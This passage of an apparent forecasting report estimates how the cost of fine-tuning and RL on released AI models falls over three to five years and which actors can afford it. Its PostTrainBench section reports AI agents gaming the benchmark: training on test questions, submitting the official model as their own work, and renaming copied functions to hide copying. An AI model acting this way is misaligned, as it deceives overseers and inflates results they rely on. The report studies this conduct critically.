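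This limit probably affects facts before methods. A student model can learn a way of solving equations from a few thousand solutions, but it has to store each fact separately. Luna's results fit this pattern. It trailed GPT-5.5 on academic knowledge but beat it on most of the agentic work. That is only a hint, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model.

A student that copies a teacher may also learn to sound like it without solving more problems. Tone, layout and length appear in every example, so the student picks them up quickly, but the reasoning that makes an answer correct differs from problem to problem. Chan and colleagues described the 2023 disagreement over this, and the answer seems to depend on the task and on how one measures success. Imitating style may raise ratings from people who judge answers by reading them, but it doesn't help code pass tests. Job A's gains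 on such tests are therefore good evidence of skill, although leaked answers may have inflated the scores.

However, Job A's partly matched examples worked as well as the fully verified ones. Perhaps the student was mainly learning working habits, such as which files to open and when to stop, which are a large part of a coding agent's skill. Such habits would be less useful in mathematics, where a wrong step ruins the solution.

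Training a model to outperform every available teacher requires RL and a way to check the model's attempts. The model generates those attempts itself, so their cost depends on GPU prices, not token prices. Stronger models help only with supporting tasks, such as rechecking answers or writing new problems and tests, which would reduce human work more than computing.

### Replacing reinforcement learning with a teacher

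As stronger teachers appear, a target that once required RL may need only copying. That switch gave Shen and colleagues their 26-fold saving.

Job B shows what the switch could be worth at a larger scale. Suppose a strong enough teacher could bring the same gain as the RL with 220 billion tokens of answers, the amount in INTELLECT-3's supervised stage, at the same cost of about $240,000. With the rule of thumb and the chip assumptions from Job C, training on them would take

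$$\frac{6 \times 12\text{ billion} \times 220\text{ billion}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \times 3600} \approx 18{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or about $36,000. The total of roughly $276,000 is a little over a quarter of the $1 million for Job B's computing. If the teacher's price then fell 3x a year for three years, its answers would cost $9,000 and the whole job less than $50,000, before staff and trial runs. The weak point is the assumption that copying can bring the whole gain. INTELLECT-3 had already trained on R1's answers before its RL began, and the RL still improved it. A much stronger teacher might close that gap, but nobody has shown that it would for this model.

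### Annual factors for the teacher term

The annual factors below are for the cost of a fixed amount of useful teacher output. They already include the effect of cheaper chips, because the teacher's price reflects it.

| Case | Annual factor | Cost falls after three years by | After five years by | Job A's teacher bill after three years | Job B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.7x | 4.9x | 14x | $73 to $267 | $49,000 |
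| Middle | 3x | 27x | 243x | $13 to $49 | $9,000 |
| Fast | 5x | 125x | 3,125x | $3 to $10 | $2,000 |

The slow case is Zhu's main estimate. The middle case follows the fall in output token prices in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, which is about the same as the rate for open models in *The Price of Progress* when cheaper chips are excluded. The fast case is close to that study's full rate for open models. A trainer could also reach it if the price fell 3x a year while better teachers reduced the number of tokens needed by 1.7x a year, but there is no good measurement of the second rate. The 13x rate is too high to use here because it counts short and long answers equally and includes the early drop in the price of new abilities.

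The choice between these cases makes little difference to the cost of the jobs as they stand. After three years, the slow and fast cases differ by at most about $260 in Job A, which is less than half the cost of the training itself at release, and by $47,000 in Job B, which is under 5% of the computing cost. The teacher factor matters more if a trainer has switched from RL to copying, because teacher output then makes up most of the cost.

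## What do the trends add up to after three to five years?

An improvement that costs $1 million on release day would cost about $160,000 after three years and $57,000 after five, if every cost follows its central estimate. If human labor gets no cheaper, it would still cost about $290,000 after three years and $220,000 after five.

### From annual factors to a bill

The $1 million job is invented. It consists of $600,000 for computing, $200,000 for teacher output, and $200,000 for staff, data and failed trials. Job B has a similar split if the trainer pays for the teacher's answers: 56% for computing, 13% for teacher output and 31% for people. The cost after $t$ years is

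$$C(t) = \frac{\$600{,}000}{(g_c\, g_N)^t} + \frac{\$200{,}000}{g_q^{\,t}} + H(t)$$

Here $g_c$ is the annual factor for GPU rents, $g_N$ for training methods and $g_q$ for teacher output. $g_c$ and $g_N$ multiply, because a job that needs half the GPU-hours at half the price costs a quarter as much. Neither factor applies to the other two terms.

In the middle case, rents fall 1.3x a year and methods improve 1.5x, so computing gets 1.95x cheaper each year. Over three years it gets 7.4x cheaper, falling from $600,000 to $81,000. Teacher output gets 3x cheaper a year, so its cost falls from $200,000 to $7,000 over the same period. If $H$ stays at $200,000, the total is $288,000.

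| Case | Annual factor, computing | Annual factor, teacher | Computing after three years | Teacher output after three years | Total after three years, $H$ constant | Total after five years, $H$ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.21x | 1.7x | $339,000 | $41,000 | $579,000 | $445,000 |
| Middle | 1.95x | 3x | $81,000 | $7,000 | $288,000 | $222,000 |
| Fast | 3x | 5x | $22,000 | $2,000 | $224,000 | $203,000 |

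In the middle case, the total cost falls 3.5-fold in three years, while the cost of computing falls 7.4-fold and the cost of teacher output falls 27-fold. The total then falls by less than a quarter over the next two years. The cost of computing drops below the $200,000 spent on people after about 20 months in the middle case, one year in the fast case, and almost six years in the slow case.

After that point, cheaper chips or teacher models change the total very little. Starting from the middle case, the job would cost $6,000 less in year three if teacher prices fell 5x a year instead of 3x. Switching to the fast case for computing would save $59,000, and halving the cost of people would save $100,000.

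### What AI agents can already do

The people on a fine-tuning project find and clean data, write and debug the training code, decide what to try next and judge the results. Company accounts contain little information about what this work costs. Epoch AI has split the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.AI into computing, staff and other costs, but it couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Those companies also do much more than fine-tune existing models.

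Experiments in which AI agents do the whole job are more useful. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code, data or advice. The 28 jobs paired each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with each of seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, medical conversations and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

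The agents were very cheap compared with an engineer, who costs about $1,200 a working day at $25,000 a month. Each job used at most $30 of GPU time. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost $600 to $750 in fees. That seems to cover all 28 jobs, or $21 to $27 each, because one job that the paper describes in detail cost $4.62 with an earlier Claude model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored almost as well for under $35, or little more than a dollar a job.

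Training by Opus 4.6 raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. That is less than half the 51.1% scored by the official versions, which the models' own developers had refined. Without any training, the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Going much further would probably take RL or distillation from stronger models.

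Agents did beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. But Google had trained its model for many purposes, while the agent only had to do well on one test. The same agent also often trained on that test's own questions, which Hugging Face hosts in a file labelled as training data. An AI judge looked for such runs, and those it caught were given the base model's score. The 89% therefore presumably comes from a run that passed, but the judge could have missed that the agent trained on the test.

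More time would not have let these agents replace an engineer. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped making progress after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before ten. Almost all the training was supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried RL, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its jobs. The experiment is therefore much more relevant to Job A than to Jobs B and C.

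The agents' results also varied a lot between attempts. On function calling, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of about 41 points. At these prices, a trainer could run the same job 20 times for less than an engineer's daily wage, but would need a reliable way to pick the best model.

Cheating makes this harder. The judge found 23 violations by five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. One agent copied a science test into its training data and repeated it ten times. Another gave up and submitted the official model as its own work. Opus 4.6 copied functions from a programming test and renamed them, which made the copying harder to spot. A trainer who wants a better model, not just a higher score, needs someone to check for cheating. Rank and colleagues think checking will get harder as agents improve, because the best agent also broke the rules most often.

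Two later projects suggest that people's experience can make agents better at the work. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents reusable procedures for planning and record-keeping, data preparation, training and evaluation. On the same test, these agents consistently beat agents that had only a command line, and each set of procedures contributed to the improvement. *RSI-Master* (2026) studies how to structure an agent's experiments. It also uses PostTrainBench, which it treats mainly as a test of finding, collecting and checking data. People only need to write such procedures once, so part of $H$ could become a cost that only the first team pays.

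### Three paths for the cost of people

If agents take over none of the work, $H$ stays at $200,000, or could rise because large RL runs need more monitoring. Pilz and colleagues warn that large-scale training is a difficult engineering problem that requires talented researchers, and that spending money on chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

At the other extreme, $H$ could halve every year, which is plausible for jobs like Job A. The best score on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, and the test doesn't include later models such as GPT-5.5. If scores kept gaining points at that pace, agents would match the official models about a year later, but the early points were the easy ones, so progress will probably slow.

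For Jobs B and C, an hour of mistakes costs far more, and the agents have not yet shown that they can run RL on hundreds of GPUs. A reasonable guess is that $H$ halves every two years, or falls by 1.4x a year. The central estimate combines this guess with the middle case for computing and teachers.

| Computing and teacher output | $H$ constant | $H$ halves every two years | $H$ halves every year |
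|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, after three years | $579,000 | $450,000 | $404,000 |
| Middle, after three years | $288,000 | $159,000 | $113,000 |
| Fast, after three years | $224,000 | $95,000 | $49,000 |
| Slow, after five years | $445,000 | $281,000 | $252,000 |
| Middle, after five years | $222,000 | $57,000 | $28,000 |
| Fast, after five years | $203,000 | $38,000 | $9,000 |

The costs below apply the central estimate to the three reference jobs. Job A uses the slow factor for training methods (1.1x) because its recipe is mature. Job C leaves out teacher output, which Cursor hasn't disclosed.

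| Job | At release | After three years | After five years | After three years, $H$ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without paying for people | $920 to $1,870 | $205 to $240 | about $100 | same |
| A, with an engineer | about $26,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $25,000 |
| B | $1.8 million | $340,000 | $130,000 | $690,000 |
| C | $48 million | $8 million | $2.7 million | $13 million |

In Job A, a firm that pays the engineer saves almost nothing unless agents do part of the work. In Job C, computing was such a large share of the bill that the total falls 3.7-fold in three years, to $13 million, even if staff costs stay constant. More than half of that $13 million is staff costs, and the $7.5 million figure for them is a guess.

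### Paying for the runs that fail

A project also pays for failed training runs. In the job that Rank and colleagues followed in detail, Opus 4.5 was improving Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions. It first tried to train with two passes over about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that scored 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The failed run took more than 60% of the job's nine hours and 20 minutes.

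That mistake cost less than $20 on a single H100, but the same lost time would cost almost $6,000 on the 512 chips used to train INTELLECT-3, at $2 per GPU-hour. Agents are cheap to use on small models partly because their mistakes cost little, and this advantage shrinks as jobs get larger.

Denain and Wu found that AI companies spend far more on trial runs than on the final run. If the $600,000 for computing covers only the final run, and that run is a quarter of all the computing, the job costs $2.8 million at release and about $400,000 after three years by the central estimate. That is still 2.5 times what the original version of the job would cost by then, but the cost falls a little faster because computing is a larger share of the bill.

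A quarter is close to MiniMax's 22.6%, but that figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share is about 12%, like Z.AI's, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. Besides failed runs, the rest of the companies' research computing included generating synthetic training data, which the teacher term already covers, and training models they never released. Someone repeating a published recipe can also skip some of the trials, which the estimate for Job B already allows for.

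### Counting the same saving twice

Savings from better training examples are the most likely to be counted twice. The middle case for methods, 1.5x a year, already assumes that fine-tuning data improves as fast as pre-training data did, and stronger teachers are one reason it would. A forecaster who then cuts GPU-hours further because teachers have improved counts the same gain twice. If fine-tuning data didn't improve at all and only faster code helped, methods would improve about 1.14x a year, and the central estimate for year three would rise from $159,000 to $262,000.

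A stronger teacher can still lower two cost terms at once without double counting. If the student needs half as many examples, the trainer buys half as much teacher output and trains on half as much text.

Switching from RL to copying replaces the cost of RL with the cost of copying, so savings from cheaper RL no longer apply. If copying could produce the whole gain in Job B, the computing and teacher output would cost about $21,000 after three years, compared with $144,000 for the RL version. If copying ever achieves this, the table overstates Job B's cost, because the cost of an improvement is that of the cheapest available method.

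The same saving can also count as hardware or software progress, depending on how hardware is measured. Chips that handle numbers with fewer bits raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. That gain counts as software progress under Epoch AI's hardware series, which adjusts for the length of the numbers, but part of it counts as hardware progress in a series that measures 16-bit operations per dollar.

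### Trends that move together

The slow, middle and fast cases treat each trend as separate, but some have common causes. A chip shortage that keeps GPU rents high would also raise computing costs for companies that sell access to teacher models. Zhu's study of token prices found that the price of a given level of capability did not fall between January and July 2026, while GPU rents were rising. This is consistent with a common cause but doesn't prove one.

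On the other hand, the same stronger models would be better teachers and better agents, and might find more efficient training methods, so fast progress in one of these areas would come with fast progress in the others.

Shared causes make the extreme totals more likely. Suppose rents, teacher prices and staff costs each have a one-in-ten chance of doing as badly as in the slow case. All three would do so in one projection in a thousand if they were independent, but in one in ten if the same event caused all three. Denain and Wu had a similar problem when they estimated the training costs of many models, so in each of their 50,000 simulations they applied one GPU price and one level of chip use to every model, because these depend mostly on the market and the period.

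Strong demand for AI can also push the trends in opposite directions, because it raises rents but pays for research into better chips and methods. In 2026 rents rose while agents got much better at fine-tuning. The slow case for rents could therefore happen alongside the fast case for people. If methods and teachers also followed their slow cases, the job would cost about $404,000 after three years.

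### Extrapolating from two or three years

Much of the evidence behind the annual factors covers only two or three years, and forecasts based on such short records can be badly wrong. In mid-2024, extending the 6% annual growth in Epoch AI's hardware series would have predicted a gain of about 9% by the end of 2025, but the actual gain was more than twofold. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024.

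Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is an improvement of about 1.5x a year over nine years, almost exactly the rate that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. Because the trend is steadier over longer periods, a projection of purchase prices over several years may be more reliable than one over a single year.

Rents have no comparable long record, and forecasts of them have recently been wrong. Sarı tracks the median rent for a group of mainstream chips that includes the H100, the A100 and the RTX 4090. The median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, although the providers that list these chips also changed over that time. A projection made in October 2024 using the middle case, in which rents fall 1.3x a year, would have given about $0.78, roughly half the actual figure.

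Professional forecasts did no better. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised rental firms in 2025 for assuming their chips would stay useful for six years. Yet rents in late 2026 were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported by Asianet Newsable. The market then turned again, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the last weeks of November.

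The starting price is uncertain too. In early November, Sarı found H200s for rent at $2.09 an hour from one provider and $13.78 from Microsoft, though the listings weren't all for identical machines. That 6.6x difference is larger than the fall in rents over five years in the middle case. Trainers who can tolerate interruptions save about 46% on mainstream chips by using spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time, though they may have to redo some work. A careful shopper may therefore get the three-year price on release day, but their costs will fall less afterwards.

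### How the range widens

An error in an annual factor compounds. If computing gets cheaper by 1.5x a year instead of 1.95x, its projected cost is too low by 1.3x after one year, 2.2x after three and 3.7x after five. The table shows the effect on the $1 million job. The high estimate combines the slow case with constant $H$, and the low estimate combines the fast case with $H$ halving every year.

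| Years after release | High | Central | Low | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $814,000 | $516,000 | $340,000 | 2.4 |
| 2 | $679,000 | $280,000 | $125,000 | 5.4 |
| 3 | $579,000 | $159,000 | $49,000 | 12 |
| 4 | $504,000 | $94,000 | $20,000 | 25 |
| 5 | $445,000 | $57,000 | $9,000 | 51 |

Most of this widening comes from the cost of people, $H$. If $H$ stays constant, the slow case is 2.6 times as expensive as the fast one after three years and 2.2 times after five, because both include the same $200,000 for people. If $H$ halves every year in both cases, the slow case is 8 times as expensive after three years and 29 times after five. Uncertainty about chips and methods therefore matters most if agents take over the human work.

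The actual cost could fall outside the high and low estimates. Rents could rise for three years, the number of trial runs could be much larger than planned, or a strong teacher could make RL unnecessary and push the cost below the low estimate. The range for year three, from $49,000 to $579,000, already covers most of the gap between what a few committed people might pay and what only a funded organisation would.

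## When does each class of actor come within reach?

Companies and governments can pay for a $1 million improvement on release day. By the central estimate, a small group with $100,000 can pay for the same improvement after about four years, and an individual with $5,000 after about eleven. If they do all the work themselves and don't count their time as a cost, the wait falls to about three years for the group and seven for the individual. These dates depend on the budget assumed for each class, and the evidence for those budgets is patchy.

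### What each class can spend

In this report, an individual is someone with $5,000 and a home computer. That is enough money to rent one H100 for about 1,800 hours at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour.

A small group has tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the calculations use $100,000. University researchers are the best-documented example. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) adds that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s running all year would provide about 35,000 GPU-hours, worth $70,000 at $2 an hour. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report, describes a research group with the same amount in Oracle cloud credits. Job A, the fine-tuning of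 a 32-billion-weight model on a teacher's examples, needs 280 GPU-hours. Job B, the million-dollar reinforcement learning project, would keep the four chips busy for 14 years. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it may have missed poorly connected universities with even less equipment.

Companies and organised criminal groups can spend millions of dollars, and the calculations assume a budget of $5 million. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes a startup, Arcee AI, that bet much of its remaining cash in late 2025 on a 33-day run to pre-train an open model. Criminals can get millions from a single ransom. The American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers about $4.4 million in 2021. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, was worth an estimated $1.5 billion.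 One of its leaders reportedly had $15 million to spend on a nuclear bomb, but failed to buy one.

A state can afford Job C, Cursor's $48 million project, as soon as the model is released, and may already own the machines. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model of about a trillion weights on shared European public computers.

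Donated computing can move an actor into a higher class. Marin, an open research project, is training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active per token, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits donated computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Under the chip assumptions for Job C, the run needs about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million to rent.

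### From a budget to a date

If a job costs $C_0$ at release and its cost falls by a constant annual factor $g$, it costs $C_0/g^t$ after $t$ years. An actor with budget $B$ can afford it once that equals $B$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g}$$

For a job that costs $1 million at release, this gives:

| Budget | Cost falls 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
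| $5,000 | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |

The 10x column is mainly for comparison, since rates that high apply to developers who build new models. In the central estimate, the total cost falls about 1.85x a year over the first three years and more slowly after that. Errors in the starting cost matter less than errors in the rate. Doubling the starting cost delays everyone by 1.7 years at 1.5x a year and by about eight months at 3x.

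The formula fails if part of the cost doesn't fall. If $H$, the cost of people, stays constant and only the rest shrinks, then

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{C_0 - H}{B - H}\right)}{\ln g}$$

which has a solution only if $B$ is larger than $H$. In the $1 million job, $H$ is $200,000. With the middle case for computing and teacher output, a group with $250,000 can afford the job after 3.8 years. A group with $200,000 never can, however cheap chips become.

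The next table applies the central estimate, in which $H$ halves every two years, to all the jobs. The figures in brackets leave out the cost of people.

| Job (cost at release) | Individual, $5,000 | Small group, $100,000 | Company, $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($26,000) | 4.7 years (at release) | at release | at release |
| Invented job ($1 million) | over 10 years (7.2) | 3.9 years (2.8) | at release |
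| B ($1.8 million) | over 10 years (7.9) | 5.7 years (3.5) | at release |
| C ($48 million) | over 10 years (over 10) | over 10 years (9.0) | 3.9 years (3.1) |

Estimates beyond five years extend the trends well past their evidence, so they mean little more than "not soon". The nine-year estimate for a small group doing Job C is also unrealistic because the job assumes 50 people working for six months, and few groups could find that many volunteers. Even for the $1 million job, the small group's date is very uncertain, ranging from 2.2 years in the low estimate to never in the high estimate, where $H$ stays constant.

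### Holding the model and running it

An actor who can pay for the training still needs enough memory to hold the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The model needs at least eight H100s at one byte per weight, and twelve at the usual two bytes with the longest texts it accepts. The chips alone would cost $200,000 to $300,000 at early-2025 prices. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 H100s.

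Renting twelve H100s costs about $33 an hour ($2.74 each), so an individual could afford to use the model for an afternoon. Keeping it available all month would cost about $24,000, which is too much for an individual and a heavy expense for a small group.

Running costs can exceed the cost of the improvement even for much smaller models. Qwen3-32B, the model in Job A, fits on one H100, which costs about $2,000 a month to rent around the clock. That is slightly more than the most expensive version of Job A without an engineer. Customers of a popular model share the cost of the hardware, but someone who has trained a private version has to keep chips running for it even when no one is using it. Running costs also fall more slowly than the cost of the improvement. If rents fall 1.3x a year, the monthly bill falls 2.2x in three years, or more if serving software improves, while the cost of the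 $1 million improvement falls 6.3x.

How much running costs matter depends on what the actor wants to do. They are negligible for a criminal who needs a few hundred answers, but may determine whether a charity can offer a free service.

Compression can reduce the memory a model needs. Multiverse Computing (2026) reports that it cut an Nvidia model from 120 billion weights to 60 billion and stayed within 5% of the original's accuracy, though that is the company's own claim. At four bits per weight, the smaller version takes up 30 GB, which just fits on a gaming card with 32 GB. The number of active weights stayed the same, so each token takes as much computing as before. Computers with large shared memory can hold much larger models. An Apple M3 Ultra with 512 GB, for example, has room for a model with 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 GB at four bits each. Running a model takes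 much less memory than training it, however, so a machine like this doesn't make Job B possible on a desktop.

Many people who have the money to improve a model lack the skill, although AI agents are taking over some of the work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that within two years AI systems will be able to find an open-weight model and, on their own, improve it for a stated purpose (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*). The agents he was discussing still scored less than half as well as the official models, so his forecast depends on continued fast progress.

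### Pooling computers over the internet

Groups that can't afford a job alone can share it, but the main obstacle is slow internet connections. GPUs in a data centre exchange updates at every training step over very fast links, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take 5,000 years with the simplest method of sharing.

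Decentralised projects get around this by having each participant train alone for many steps and then send a heavily compressed record of what changed. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality about as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one data centre.

The largest runs of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in who could take part:

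| Run | Date | Weights | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | over 800 machines, doing RL on an existing model |
| DiLoCoX-107B | July 2025 | 107 billion | not stated |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | about 20, each with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Teutonic-I | June to August 2026 | 10 billion | open competition |

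Covenant-72B had no list of approved participants, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, which cost about $47,000 a month to rent at late-2026 list prices. A small group could afford that but an individual could not, although *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as fully democratised. The model scored 67.1% on the MMLU knowledge test, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. 0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant's run was the largest, because its DiLoCoX-107B came eight months earlier. When 0G Labs made that claim, it had only just begun retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights at the end.

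The Pluralis-8B training run did let individuals take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run's 330 machines trained for 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. On the Job C assumptions, the same work would take about 29,000 H100-hours, or $58,000 in rent, which is about $175 per machine. But participants didn't each get a model, because each machine held only one slice of the network and the design aims to keep any single party from having all the weights.

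Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had grown about 20x a year, against 5x for the frontier, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. Improving a released model takes far less compute than training a frontier one. Covenant-72B's training used about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or roughly 530,000 GPU-hours under the Job C assumptions, so a loose group of strangers has already assembled about enough compute for Job B.

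RL should suit such groups better than pre-training, because most of the machines only generate attempts and don't have to exchange updates with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that these machines could use consumer GPUs. But they need new copies of the model as training changes it. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that sending a 16 GB model takes 1.3 seconds inside a data centre and 128 seconds over a one-gigabit connection. At the slower speed, Job B's 212 GB model would take 28 minutes to send, longer than the 25 minutes that each of INTELLECT-3's RL steps lasted. Training only an adapter would make the transfer much smaller, but each machine would still have to hold the full model, which rules out most home computers.

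People also have to keep cooperating. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that Covenant's developers left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had coordinated their run, because they believed one person really controlled it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described their successors' plan to train a trillion-weight model that May, but the model Teutonic published after its summer competition had 10 billion weights.

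That competition may still be the better template for improving a released model. Participants took the current best version, trained it further on their own, and replaced it if theirs was clearly better. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 such challenges succeeded. Participants didn't need fast connections to one another, and the cost was spread over time as well as across people.

### More actors, mostly with ordinary aims

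The number of actors who can afford an improvement may grow faster than its cost falls, because small budgets are much more common than large ones. Suppose the number of actors who can spend at least $B$ dollars is proportional to $B^{-\alpha}$, a pattern that large fortunes roughly follow. Then

$$\frac{N(t)}{N(0)} = \left(\frac{C(0)}{C(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N(t)$ is the number who can afford the job after $t$ years. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the central estimate's 6.3-fold fall in cost over three years means 16 times as many actors. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it means only 2.5 times as many. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for people who might improve AI models, so the formula only shows what the answer depends on.

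The number of actors able to run a job can also grow in jumps. Many academic groups have about four GPUs, so when a job that needed eight GPUs needs only four, many of these groups become able to run it almost at once. The same happens when a job first fits into the memory of a common gaming card.

Very few of these people want to cause mass harm. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons: Aum Shinrikyo's, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. But even a tiny share can matter as the number of capable actors grows. If one capable actor in 10,000 meant harm, an increase from 1,000 capable actors to 16,000 would raise the expected number of dangerous ones from 0.1 to 1.6.

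The historical count is hard to interpret because it mixes how many people wanted to do this with how many had the means to try. Aum was rich and recruited scientists but still failed with biological weapons, which suggests that money was not what held it back. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the group, attributed the failure partly to a lack of practical laboratory experience, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). For a group like that, a cheaper improvement to a model matters only if the model can make up for the missing experience. Failure didn't discourage the cult, according to Bleek, so a group that can afford more attempts may well make them. But NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* stresses how few cases there are to learn from. Fraud and ransomware are different because they are profitable and many people already commit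 them.

Ordinary users have a lot to gain. In the 2024 survey, 70% to 80% of academics used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. Lower costs would let them study larger models with the equipment they have. Small firms can adapt models to their needs and run them on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data private and stops a supplier from changing the model without notice. Alice, which sells training data for AI safety, says Inflection AI fine-tuned a 120-billion-weight Nvidia model to flatter users less and avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. Alice reports a 30% better alignment score, though it is advertising its own product.

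For languages with few speakers, the cost per speaker may decide whether anyone does the work. Job A with a paid engineer costs about $26,000, or 52 cents per speaker for a language with 50,000 speakers. By the central estimate, this would fall to 9 cents per speaker after five years, and a volunteer could do the job for the cost of the computing and the teacher model. Finding a teacher may be the harder part, because a stronger model that has seen little text in the language can't supply good examples. Speakers would have to write or check many of them by hand.

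## Will anyone still improve an old model once newer ones are free to download?

Hardly anyone will improve an old model's general skills, such as programming or mathematics, because a newer open-weight model usually has the same skills within a year and needs no further training. People will still improve an old model if newer ones lack the skill they want, if they have built something on the old model and switching is expensive, or if developers stop releasing comparable weights.

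Newer free models undermine many of the dates estimated above. By the central estimate, a small group with $100,000 has to wait almost four years before it can afford a $1 million improvement, and it wouldn't wait that long if a newer free model could already do the job.

### How quickly newer open models catch up

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag for each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test was lenient, since an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in 5% of repeated estimates. If the open model's score had to be higher outright,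 the lag would be six months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate it, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve degraded versions. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten.

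For someone who already has an old open model, the speed at which open models improve matters more than the lag. On Epoch AI's scale, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 113 in July 2023 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, a gain of about 14 points a year. Further training can also raise a single model's score a lot. DeepSeek released V3, which scored 133, in December 2024, and by May 2025 had built a version of R1 on it that scored 142. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used for the two models differ by about $0.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost about $1.6 million under the chip assumptions for Job C. But the best open models gain nine points in about eight months at 14 points a year, so anyone who spent $1.6 million on a similar improvement would have had about that long before a free model matched it.

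People with modest hardware also get newer models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. The card has since become much more expensive, so the finding now applies to fewer people. Someone who already owns one can still replace an old model with a newer one of the same size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, in September 2024. Qwen3-32B scored 67% seven months later, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% three months after that.

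### The argument from marginal risk

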